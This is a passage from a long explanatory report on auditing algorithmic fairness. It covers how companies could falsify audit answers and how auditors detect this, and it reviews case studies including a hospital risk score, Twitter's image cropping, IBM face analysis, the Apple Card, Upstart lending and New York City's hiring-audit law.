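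This rate is hard to measure. The 94.2% figure covers only mistakes in guessing sex, but two sources can differ for many other reasons even when the company is honest. Wang, Baumann and colleagues found differences between chatbots' websites and APIs that they could not reproduce by changing the settings. An auditor can measure ordinary variation by repeating the same input on each source, but she cannot learn from this how far an honest company's API would differ from its live site.

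The auditor should not simply ask the company for this estimate, because Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company that controls it can make any falsification undetectable. In the example with 43 mismatches, the company could say that 34% of answers usually differ for technical reasons. The auditor would then expect 43 mismatches and see nothing unusual. The researchers recommend independent sources such as censuses and demographic surveys. An auditor can use these to estimate how accurately names predict sex, but not how often a company's software gives inconsistent answers.

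#### Choosing the second source

Checking a company's answers against outside data is easier in insurance pricing than in hiring. An insurer's website shows a price immediately, so an auditor can enter a profile there and send the same profile to the insurer's audit API within minutes. An employer may take weeks to reply to a fictitious application, and the reply may reflect a recruiter's decision, so a mismatch with the software's recommendation would be weak evidence that the employer had misled the auditor.

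For hiring, an auditor could instead ask real applicants what decision they received and look them up in the employer's records. This could make the matching almost perfect and would also reveal applicants whom the employer had left out. Suppose a large employer had falsified its records in the same proportions as in the example, turning about 10% of women's rejections into acceptances. An auditor who checked the records of 15 randomly chosen women whom the employer had actually rejected would have about an 80% chance of finding at least one false record. Volunteers would not be a random sample, but even one well-documented contradiction would justify asking the employer for an explanation.

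The second source also has to be independent in practice. If a company recognises the auditor when she uses its public website, it can treat her differently there too. Ordinary customers' records are safer evidence because they show decisions the company made before it knew anyone would check them.

### Using answers the auditor already knows

An auditor without a second source may still know what some of the answers should be. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who has a private set of cases with known correct outcomes. She sends these cases to the company and becomes suspicious if it gets too many wrong. The set has to be private because a company that knew the correct outcomes and how many errors she allows could choose answers that passed both the fairness test and the accuracy test.

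Altered answers can be hard to detect because unaltered systems also make mistakes. Suppose an auditor sends 400 cases, half from each group, and the system's unaltered answers include 60 errors. Because error rates vary between systems, the auditor accepts up to 80. The company can hide a 10-point disparity between the groups by changing as few as 20 answers. Even if every change adds an error, the total is 80, which is within the limit.

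*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* measures the size of this problem with models trained on photos of celebrities and on US census data. The simulated companies could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. The researchers then varied the number of queries from 100 to 5,000. In one of the four cases, detecting whether a person in a photo was smiling, more queries eventually left no room to hide a disparity. Good models give nearly the same results on this task, so the auditor could set a strict limit on errors. In the other three cases, some disparity remained hidden however many queries the auditor sent.

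Knowing the correct outcomes helps an auditor even less when they are equally common in both groups. If equal shares of men and women can do the job, a company can report equal selection rates without its answers looking inaccurate. In hiring, auditors also seldom know the correct outcomes for people the employer rejected. Comparing the company's answers with the live system's decisions avoids this problem because the auditor needs to know only what the company decided.

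#### Hiding the questions

Godinot and colleagues consider an auditor who mixes some check questions into her queries. She already knows the system's real answers to these, perhaps from the company's public service. If the company changes m of n answers, and the auditor includes k check questions, the chance of catching at least one change is approximately

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k,

where q is the probability that the company cannot recognise a check question. The table shows the results for 400 queries and 50 check questions.

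| Disparity hidden | Answers changed | Check questions the company cannot recognise | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 | All | 22% |
| 10 points | 20 | All | 92% |
| 10 points | 20 | Half | 72% |

To improve these odds, Godinot and colleagues suggest asking the company to answer many more questions than the auditor needs. She then retrieves only the answers she wants through private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that hides her selection from the company. One version also lets her verify that the company did not alter the answers after committing to them. To be confident of passing, a company would have to change many more answers, which would make it easier to catch.

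The technique requires no changes to the company's model, but the company has to take part, and a regulator would probably need to make it do so. Even with the questions hidden, the auditor would still need some independently collected answers to notice if the company used a different model for the whole audit.

### What access to the model or a cryptographic proof can add

Goyal and colleagues found that access to a model's internals barely improved estimates of a fairness gap but helped detect false answers. They trained and tested their detectors on simulated answers from 1,500 small classifiers.

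Each detector's score was how often it rated a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Detectors given only the final predictions scored 0.50, the same as a coin toss, regardless of their size or how many queries they had. Adding the model's raw score (the number behind its yes-or-no prediction) raised the average by 0.08. The internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05, bringing the average with full access to about 0.69.

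That is a clear improvement, but an auditor could not rely on it to decide whether a particular answer was false. The simulated company also supplied real internal data, though for a different input than the one queried. Goyal and colleagues reasonably expect falsifying several layers consistently to be harder than changing a prediction. They did not test a company that gave the auditor a different model with matching internal data.

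An auditor who receives the whole model can run it herself, so the company cannot change individual answers. She still has to confirm that the company uses the same model for customers' decisions, which she could do by comparing the model's answers with a sample of live decisions.

Cryptography can solve the narrower problem of whether a company calculated its answer correctly. A zero-knowledge proof lets the company prove this for data it has committed to, without revealing the data. *ZK-SR117* (2026) demonstrates such proofs for a demographic parity gap, using 32,768 rows of real US mortgage applications from 2022. A random number influences which rows enter the calculation, so a bank cannot pick the most flattering ones. The proven gap was within 0.3 percentage points of the true value, and each of the 32 proofs took less than four seconds to produce.

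Such a proof could replace part of Guidehouse's work by showing that Meta had calculated its figures correctly, without anyone repeating the calculation. But a bank that entered false decisions before committing to the data could produce an equally valid proof. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that proofs auditors produce about their own work have a similar weakness, since an auditor who colludes with the company can start from false answers. It proposes having several auditors report over many rounds, so that honest auditors can compare each new report with earlier ones.

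Godinot and colleagues also mention secure hardware, which can attest to what software a machine is running. The auditor then has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

### What a company can change after the audit

An honest answer during an audit does not commit the company to anything afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a company could increase a disparity after passing an audit if it kept its answers the same only for the people the auditor had checked. The largest possible increase is at least

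(N − B) ÷ s,

where B is the number of people checked, s is the size of the larger group, and N is the number of people whose results could change in a way that increases the disparity.

In the hiring example, N is 82, counting the 40 men the software refused and the 42 women it passed. If the auditor checked 50 of those 82 people, the company could still reverse the other 32 results, which would widen the gap between men and women by 32 points, from 18 to 50. The formula assumes that the auditor knows whom to check. If she picked 50 of the 200 applicants at random, she would cover only about 20 of the 82, and the gap could grow by more than 60 points.

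These limits are for the worst case. Verma and colleagues assume the company wants the largest possible disparity and can build a model that gives any answers the company chooses. A real employer also wants to hire good staff, and a 60-point increase would be easy to notice in its overall results. In the paper's simulations with ordinary models, the disparities grew by less than the formula allows. Checking more people reduced the possible increase but did not eliminate it.

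Repeating a smaller audit at times the company cannot predict is therefore more useful than running a larger one once. An outside auditor can do this by querying the system directly, but an auditor who depends on company access needs an agreement that lets her return.

### Why real mismatches don't prove deception

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues write that fairwashing is "not theoretical" and give TikTok and Meta as examples. The studies they cite found problems with data, but neither found that a company had falsified anything. Both studies concerned political content rather than fairness between groups.

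#### TikTok's research API

TikTok offers researchers an API for studying public posts. In the spring of 2024, Philipp Darius and colleagues used it to collect videos from European political parties before and after the European Parliament elections. Some of the figures looked wrong, so the researchers wrote a program to collect the same figures from TikTok's website (Darius 2024, *Researcher Data Access Under the DSA*). The API gave almost correct numbers of likes but greatly understated views and shares. It also combined comments with saves and stopped collecting an account's followers after about 3,000.

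The researchers could not have confirmed the problem without a second source. But the pattern looks more like a fault than deception. Darius suspected that the API was drawing on an outdated or incorrect database. TikTok's staff promised to fix the problem, and by July only marginal differences remained. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking TikTok's Data Access Illusion* attributes problems with the company's research tools to a rushed rollout.

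Posts can also be missing for ordinary reasons. In *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) used automated test accounts to record more than 4,000 posts that TikTok and Instagram recommended during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections. When they looked for the same posts in the companies' research APIs, they found about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts.

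Both companies limited which posts researchers could access. Meta, for example, excluded accounts with too few followers. Such rules can bias an audit even if every post the API returns is genuine. If people from one group are more likely to have small accounts, the API will under-represent them.

These results contradict an example in the two-source paper. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest that a social network's API should match its website exactly, so any discrepancy would indicate intentional manipulation. By that standard, half of the Instagram posts in this study would be evidence of manipulation.

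#### Meta's 2020 election studies

Meta let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* says that Meta could not censor the findings and that the lead academics had the final say over what they wrote. In one experiment, Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook users a chronological feed and left others with the feed arranged by Meta's algorithm. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithm's feed than in the chronological one.

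But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed algorithm during the experiment to limit misinformation about voter fraud, and that Guess and colleagues did not report them. Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around the same time.

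A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. If the share from untrustworthy sources in the chronological feed is set at 100, the share in the algorithm's feed was 59. If the emergency changes had reduced the algorithm's share by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them (59 ÷ 0.76). That is 22% lower than in the chronological feed, instead of 41% lower. This probably overstates the effect, because the changes covered only part of the experiment. The two studies also defined untrustworthy sources differently.

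Users with the algorithm's feed did see fewer untrustworthy sources, so this was not fairwashing. The results may have been accurate for the months studied but misleading about Facebook at other times. Bagchi and colleagues raise only the possibility that a company could change its algorithm during a study to look better. Meta had another obvious reason to change its algorithm, since it was trying to limit false claims about an election.

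The second dataset came from Meta too, so it was not an independent check. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* notes that an earlier Meta programme for sharing data with academics also turned out to contain errors. Bagchi and colleagues recommend that platforms disclose major changes to their algorithms. A log of changes would have let readers see the problem as soon as the study came out.

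#### Looking for the cause

An auditor who finds a mismatch can test several explanations before she accuses the company of deception.

| Possible cause | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| The system changed between the two collections | Collect from both sources at the same time |
| The system varies its answers | Repeat identical inputs on each source |
| The company's rules exclude some cases | Compare the missing cases with the published rules |
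| The API has a software fault | Check whether the errors also affect groups and figures that make no difference to the audit's result |
| The API runs a different version of the system | Ask for records of which version ran on each source, and when |
| The company falsified the answers | Check whether the mismatches consistently make the system look fairer, then seek logs, messages or testimony that explain them |

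Mismatches between the two sources could be innocent even if they all make the system look fairer. For example, the company might have installed a fairer new model on the audit API before releasing it to customers. The two-source procedure labels a company "manipulative" when the sources disagree too often, but "inconsistent" would be more accurate. An auditor can still reject the API's results without knowing the cause of the mismatches, because those results do not describe the system that customers use.

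Two sources can also agree when a company is trying to influence what a regulator sees. Reuters reported, based on internal documents, that Meta had tried to reduce the number of scam ads Japanese regulators would find in its public ad library (Carrier Management, 2025). Meta deleted those ads from its platforms as well as from the library, so comparing the two would not have revealed a mismatch. Meta told reporters that the removals were genuine enforcement (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

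## What happened when findings were checked against company records

Users, researchers and campaigners have sometimes reported a disparity based on limited evidence, and a company or regulator has then checked for it in fuller data. Five well-documented cases involve a health-risk score, Twitter's photo previews, software that classifies people by sex from photos, the Apple Card and the online lender Upstart.

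The table groups the results by what the later check found. "Confirmed" means the check found the reported disparity using the same or a very similar measure. "Not confirmed" means the check tested for the disparity and did not find it. "Different measure" means the check tested something else, so the original finding remains unresolved.

| Original finding | Who checked it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
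| Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same health-risk score | The software's maker | Confirmed |
| Twitter's cropping software preferred white people to Black people | Twitter's staff | Confirmed, though the result depended on the test |
| The cropping software preferred men to women | Twitter's staff | Not confirmed; it preferred women |
| The cropping software focused on women's bodies | Twitter's staff, then outside researchers | Not confirmed by Twitter; the outsiders found it in one kind of photo |
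| Face-analysis software made the most mistakes with darker-skinned women | IBM, then outside researchers | Different measure from IBM; confirmed by the outsiders |
| Apple Card gave wives lower credit limits than their husbands | New York's financial regulator | Not confirmed as discrimination, after adjusting for credit history |
| Upstart charged more to people who had attended minority-serving colleges | An independent monitor | Different measure |

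### A health-risk score that predicted costs

Many US hospitals offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to patients with complex health problems. The help is expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose who gets it. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used products in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019).

An outsider could not have tested this software with invented patients, because it scored people from their insurance claims. The researchers worked with a large hospital that used the software and could supply both the scores and the patients' medical records, so they did not need the maker's help. They had no contact with the maker until they had finished their analysis, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could publish. A customer can therefore give an auditor deployment records that the maker has had no chance to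 select.

The records covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The researchers estimated that if the software had ranked equally sick patients equally, the Black share of those who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

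The disparity arose because the software predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and hospitals treated that prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for white patients. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, the following year's costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

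An auditor who compared the scores only with costs would therefore have found little sign of bias. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They argue that an audit should identify who chose a system's objective and why.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of this choice by training three models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

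| What the model predicted | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model identified. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which might be a drawback for a hospital that mainly wanted to save money.

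Doctors, who made some of the enrolment decisions, corrected only a little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

After the researchers contacted the maker, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. At the same risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The maker and the researchers then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

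This is the clearest confirmation among the five cases. The maker looked for the same kind of disparity in a much larger dataset and reported a result that reflected badly on its own product. However, outsiders can't check the national figures, and the 84% reduction came from an experiment. When the study was published, Obermeyer and colleagues were still working with the maker, without pay, to include the improvements in a future version, so the study doesn't show that hospitals received a fairer product.

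### Twitter's photo previews

Twitter, now called X, began using software in 2018 to crop large photos for previews. The software predicted which point in a photo people would look at first and cropped the photo around that point. In September 2020, users posted examples in which it kept a lighter-skinned person in the preview and cropped out a darker-skinned one. In a well-known example, it kept the US senator Mitch McConnell and cropped out Barack Obama.

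Twitter had already tested the software for bias and found none. According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), its staff had joined pairs of faces into single images and recorded which face the software selected. They compared white people with Black, Indian and Asian people, and men with women, with 200 trials per comparison.

Two hundred trials were too few to rule out a modest bias. If the software picked one group 54% of the time on average, 200 trials would have had only about a one-in-five chance of producing a statistically significant result. Twitter would have needed roughly 1,200 trials to raise that chance to 80%.

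#### The larger test

In *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), three Twitter employees, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, repeated the test with photos of celebrities, using 10,000 pairs for each combination of race and sex. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) summarised the results as differences from a 50–50 split. The table converts these differences into selection rates and adds the ratio between the rates.

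| People in the photos | Preferred group | How often the software chose it | Other group's rate ÷ preferred group's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Women | 58% | 0.72 |
| Black and white people | White people | 54% | 0.85 |
| Black and white women | White women | 57% | 0.75 |
| Black and white men | White men | 52% | 0.92 |

In the larger test, the software tended to prefer white people, as users had said. Some users had also posted examples of it choosing men over women, but the test found that it tended to choose women. This difference was larger than the one between Black and white people. The users had found a real problem, but a few examples couldn't show how large it was or every group it affected.

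The race result also depended on how Yee and colleagues combined the photos. When they scored each photo separately and compared the highest scores, the results favored Black men over white men, and the advantage of white women over Black women shrank. The results still favored women over men.

Contrast with the background may explain the change. Most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out more. In 92 trials with faces on plain white backgrounds, a Twitter user found that the software favored Black people. Yee and colleagues call their explanation speculative, but these results show that an auditor could reach opposite conclusions about race by using different photos.

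Twitter's staff had access to the software but tested it on public photos of celebrities rather than pictures that users had posted. This let other researchers repeat the work, and Twitter published its code to help them. However, the study did not measure how often the software cropped Black people out of pictures posted on Twitter. The company could have tested a sample of real posts as well.

#### Crops of women's bodies

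Users had also complained that the software sometimes cropped photos to a woman's chest or legs. Yee and colleagues examined 100 photos of men and 100 of women, choosing tall images with more than one area likely to attract attention. In each group, the software centred at most three crops on something other than the head, usually a detail like the number on a sports shirt. Twitter said it had found no evidence of objectification.

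In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane later tested Twitter's published code on 336 photos of women at red-carpet events. In 138 of them, or 41%, the crop focused on the woman's body. The rate ranged from 19% to 79% across photo albums.

The two studies' findings are more alike than their numbers. Prabhu and colleagues deliberately chose full-length photos with company logos in the background, and the software often focused on a logo beside the woman's body. Yee and colleagues had also found that the software tended to focus on text and numbers. The figure of three in 100 is a better guide to celebrity photos in general and 41% to red-carpet photos, but neither is an estimate for all photos on Twitter.

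Prabhu and colleagues tested only photos of women, so they could not show that the software treated women worse than men. They did show that the problem was avoidable, because on the same photos Google's cropping tool cut off part of the face only three times and a crop based on Apple's software never did. A company that relied on the average from Twitter's first check could easily have missed a serious problem for people photographed at these events.

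#### What Twitter changed

In March 2021, Twitter began testing previews that showed standard-shaped photos in full on iPhones and Android phones. All users of those phones had them by May, when Twitter published the study. Yee and colleagues had recommended removing automatic cropping rather than trying to equalise the selection rates. Even a system that selected every group equally often would still single out one person in a photo as the most important, and the user who posted it would have no say.

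### IBM's answer to *Gender Shades*

*Gender Shades*, an MIT Media Lab study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that classified faces as male or female. The researchers used photos of members of parliament, with a roughly even mix of men and women and of lighter and darker skin. Error rates for darker-skinned women ranged from 20.8% to 34.7%. For lighter-skinned men, Microsoft's error rate was 0% and IBM's was 0.3%.

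The researchers tested the software in May 2017 and sent their results to the companies that December, without naming any company in the paper. They published the names in February 2018. All three companies released new versions within about seven months of receiving the results.

IBM also tested its new software on a similar set of photos. Quartz's *If you're a darker-skinned woman* reported that IBM said the error rate for darker-skinned women was about 3.5% and described this as a nearly tenfold increase in accuracy.

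An independent retest in August 2018 found a much higher error rate than IBM had reported. On the original photos, IBM's new software still misclassified 17% of darker-skinned women. The main known difference in method was that IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%, while the outside researchers had counted every answer.

Suppose the software examines 1,000 photos of darker-skinned women and gets 170 wrong. Its confidence is at least 99% for 700 of those photos, and it gets 24 of them wrong. Counting only these confident answers gives an error rate of 3.4%, but leaves out the 146 mistakes the software made on the other 300 photos.

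IBM's figure could be useful to a customer who ignores uncertain answers, but that customer would also need to know how many photos the software leaves unanswered in each group. If it left 30% of the photos of darker-skinned women unanswered and 2% of the photos of lighter-skinned men, the gap in error rates might look small only because the disparity was in the unanswered photos instead.

#### The independent retest

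*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports that in the August 2018 retest, all three companies' systems still had their highest error rates for darker-skinned women, but the gaps had narrowed considerably.

| Company | Gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates, May 2017 | Same gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Megvii | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
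| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |

The researchers had not given the companies the test photos, but the original paper contained enough information to recreate the set. The new versions may therefore have been tuned to these photos and may perform less well on others. The retest was independent of the companies but not of the original researchers, since Buolamwini co-wrote both studies.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested software from Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not covered. The error rates for darker-skinned women were 31.4% for Amazon and 22.5% for Kairos. This suggests that being named had encouraged the other companies to improve, but nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so their software might have been improving too, from a worse starting point.

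Neither IBM nor the researchers checked customers' records, so the retests could not show how many real people the software had misclassified. The retests also covered only one task. In 2019, the US standards agency NIST tested how well 189 face-recognition algorithms could tell whether two photos showed the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. In June 2020, IBM left the face-recognition market, and Microsoft and Amazon suspended sales to the police.

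### The Apple Card complaints

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019, and the bank decided who got credit and how much. That November, a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple described a similar experience. Within days, Goldman Sachs reviewed both couples' files and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'.

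The husbands and wives in these comparisons differed in more than sex, so the comparisons were not true paired tests. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the spouses in couples who complained typically had different credit scores. Sometimes only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one. Lenders assess each applicant's own credit history, so sharing a bank account does not entitle a couple to the same limit.

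The department, which regulates banks in New York, obtained Goldman Sachs's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the period from the card's launch to the first complaints. It used regression analysis, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. It also reviewed several thousand pages of records and interviewed people who had complained.

It concluded that women and men with "equivalent credit characteristics" had similar results, and found no evidence of unlawful disparate treatment or disparate impact. For each person who had complained to the department, the bank could identify lawful reasons for its decision, such as debt or missed payments.

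The data were far better evidence than a few couples' experiences, and they make it unlikely that the bank generally held women to a stricter standard. But equal treatment of applicants with similar credit doesn't mean that men and women got equal amounts of credit. In the invented example below, a lender approves 90% of applicants with a long credit history and 30% of those with a short one, regardless of sex.

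| | Long history | Short history | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 630 of 700 (90%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | 720 of 1,000 (72%) |
| Women approved | 360 of 400 (90%) | 180 of 600 (30%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) |

A regression that adjusts for credit history would find no difference between men and women. Without the adjustment, the impact ratio is 54 ÷ 72, or 0.75. Both results are correct, as with the employment-gap tool described earlier.

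The law lets lenders consider how likely an applicant is to repay, so an unadjusted gap doesn't prove discrimination. But if the lender gives too much weight to the length of a credit history, adjusting for that length would hide the effect of the mistake. An auditor should publish both the unadjusted and adjusted gaps, then test whether the factors that explain the difference between them predict repayment.

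The department did not treat its finding as proof that access to credit was fair, and it called for changes to credit scoring and lending laws. It noted that almost all the people who complained had previously got credit without difficulty. The complaints were therefore limited as evidence about people whom banks regularly refuse, since those people had less reason to be surprised by another refusal.

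Goldman Sachs and Apple made changes even though the regulator had not confirmed the allegation. The bank dropped a rule that made customers wait six months before appealing their credit limit. An explanation of how the bank set credit terms was added to the Apple Card website, and a new programme advised some rejected applicants on how to qualify. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had received a card. These changes addressed poor explanations and customer service rather than a difference between men and women.

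### Upstart and the price of a college

In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center (SBPC), a US advocacy group, published a test of Upstart's loan prices that compared applicants who were alike except for the college they had attended. The group concluded that Upstart charged more to people from colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the findings.

Upstart, the SBPC and a civil rights organisation, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, then agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as a monitor. Under the agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), the monitor would examine whether the model had an adverse impact on any protected group and, if so, whether a less discriminatory alternative would predict as well. This was broader than the question of whether two otherwise similar applicants paid different prices because of their colleges.

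#### Upstart had already changed the model

Upstart also changed its use of college data before the monitor began testing. It had grouped colleges by their students' average admissions test scores. It replaced those scores with graduates' median incomes and adjusted the figures for minority-serving colleges.

Suppose graduates of minority-serving colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above the average for its group. Upstart would treat it like a college in the other group whose graduates earn $55,000, which is 10% above that group's average.

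The adjustment makes the two groups of colleges equal on average, but Upstart defined a minority-serving college as one where at least 80% of students belong to the same minority group, so a college where 70% of students are Black would not benefit. The definition also differs from those in federal law.

Because of these changes, the monitor could not have confirmed the SBPC's result just by testing the current model. If the test showed no difference between colleges, that might have meant either that the original result was wrong or that Upstart had since fixed the problem.

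#### What the monitor measured

The monitor, Relman Colfax, found lower approval rates for Black applicants. Its report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021), explains that the monitor calculated the gap without adjusting for creditworthiness. The monitor treated the gap as a reason to search for a less discriminatory model rather than as proof of a violation.

New York's regulator had asked whether applicants with similar credit got similar results, while Upstart's monitor used a different method, so the findings about Apple Card and Upstart don't show that either lender was fairer. If the methods had been swapped, Upstart might have looked better and Goldman Sachs might have looked worse.

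The monitor's results on prices were more closely related to the original complaint, but the monitor compared protected groups rather than colleges. An NAACP Legal Defense Fund press release (2021) listed the absence of significant price disparities first among the key findings. The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), adds that Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced some higher interest rates, but none of the differences exceeded the monitor's threshold for practical significance.

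Upstart's process could also turn a difference in price into a difference in approvals. The software calculated an interest rate for each applicant, and Upstart declined the application if that rate was above every eligible lender's maximum. For example, if every lender had a maximum of 30%, an applicant with a calculated rate of 29% would get an expensive offer and one with a rate of 31% would get no offer. An auditor who compared only the offers people received would miss the highest calculated rates.

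The monitor also checked whether any input to the model was a close proxy for race, such as a variable whose predictive value came mainly from its correlation with race, and found none. But machine-learning models can combine several harmless-looking inputs into a proxy, and the monitor's method could not rule this out.

None of these tests settled the dispute about college prices. Relman Colfax took no position on the SBPC's study and noted that its own methods differed. Its monitorship revealed an approval gap that the original test had not measured, so calling the outcome a confirmation or a refutation would be misleading.

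#### What Upstart accepted

Upstart adopted nearly all the monitor's recommendations, including improved methods of searching for less discriminatory models. The main exception was the monitor's standard for deciding when an alternative model was accurate enough. The monitor warned that lenders might rarely adopt an alternative if it had to perform exactly as well as the original, but acknowledged that a court could agree with Upstart.

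According to Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report*, Upstart instead offered its own alternative and said it could substantially reduce the approval gap. The monitor did not validate that claim. Upstart had earlier called racial gaps in approval "an industry-wide challenge", quoted in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. That may be true, but it doesn't show whether Upstart could have reduced its own gap.

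Regulators have since pursued a similar concern about another lender. National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI-Based Fair Lending Violations* describes a settlement with a student-loan company whose model allegedly used the default rates of borrowers from each college. The state alleged that this led to worse results for some racial groups and that the company had not tested its models for unequal effects. These allegations are weaker evidence than published test results.

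### Why the known cases may be unrepresentative

Nobody knows how often company records confirm an outside finding, because companies don't have to publish every check. Suppose companies investigate 100 reported disparities and confirm 60, but publish only 10 of those confirmations and 30 of the 40 results that cleared the companies. The confirmation rate among published checks would be 25%, although the real rate was 60%.

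The bias could also run the other way, because researchers and journalists may be more interested in a confirmed disparity than in a complaint that was not confirmed. Someone also has to notice the problem and draw attention to it. The Apple Card complaints spread partly because they came from prominent people in the technology industry, while a rejected applicant with few followers might never have prompted an investigation.

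A company that checks its own system also chooses the data, the measure and the threshold. Twitter's first test was too small to detect a modest bias, and IBM left out its software's less confident answers. Neither company needed to falsify anything to get a reassuring result. A company's admission that its product is biased is usually more convincing, because the company has less to gain from it, but the company can still understate the problem or overstate how well it fixed it.

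More recent checks have had some of the same difficulties. When the UK regulator adjusted for expected claims, most of the difference in insurance prices between areas disappeared. Meta's official reviewer checked agreed targets rather than the cost of reaching people. At pymetrics, the company's earlier overall figures were reassuring, but Stanford-led researchers found disparities in individual positions in 2026.

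An auditor can make a later check easier to interpret by agreeing on a few things before anyone opens the records:

- **The original claim.** The auditor repeats the first test as closely as possible before adding new measures.
- **The version.** The company keeps a copy of the system that produced the disputed results, even if it has already released a new one.
- **The adjustments.** The auditor reports the gap before and after adjusting for other factors, and explains why each factor is legitimate.
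- **The missing cases.** The auditor counts the people or answers that the check leaves out, separately for each group.

For Upstart, this would have meant rerunning the SBPC's test on the model that had set the disputed prices, then examining approval rates. The monitor could have determined whether the original finding was correct, whether Upstart's changes had removed the difference between colleges, and whether Black applicants were still less likely to get a loan.

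## What auditors can obtain by law or by a company's choice

Upstart's monitor could test the lending model because Upstart had agreed to the testing. An auditor without such an agreement may be able to use a law that requires companies to publish results, share data with researchers or give people their own records. Some companies also publish code voluntarily. The table shows what each route offers as of December 2026.

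| Route | What it yields | Who can use it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Selection rates and impact ratios for hiring tools | Anyone can read the summaries; the employer hires the auditor | Employers that decide the law doesn't apply to them |
| EU Digital Services Act, public data | Posts and figures already visible on very large platforms | Independent researchers, including those at non-profits | Who saw what, and why |
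| EU Digital Services Act, vetted access | Internal data from the same platforms | Researchers whom a national regulator has approved | Smaller companies, including most hiring vendors and insurers |
| EU AI Act | Documents, datasets and sometimes source code | Regulators | Outside auditors have no access of their own |
| Personal data requests | A company's records about each person who asks | Individuals in the EU and UK | People who don't ask |
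| Published code | The parts of a system that the company releases | Anyone | Whatever the company leaves out |

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants in the city must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the audit results on its website, and tell applicants about the tool. The summary gives an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, but the employer can keep using the tool whatever the ratios are.

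For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every summary they could find up to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central list and some employers replaced old results with new ones at the same web address. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, posted by 31 organisations. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a report.

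In an earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers. Eighteen of the employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the notice for applicants.

#### Who decides whether the law applies

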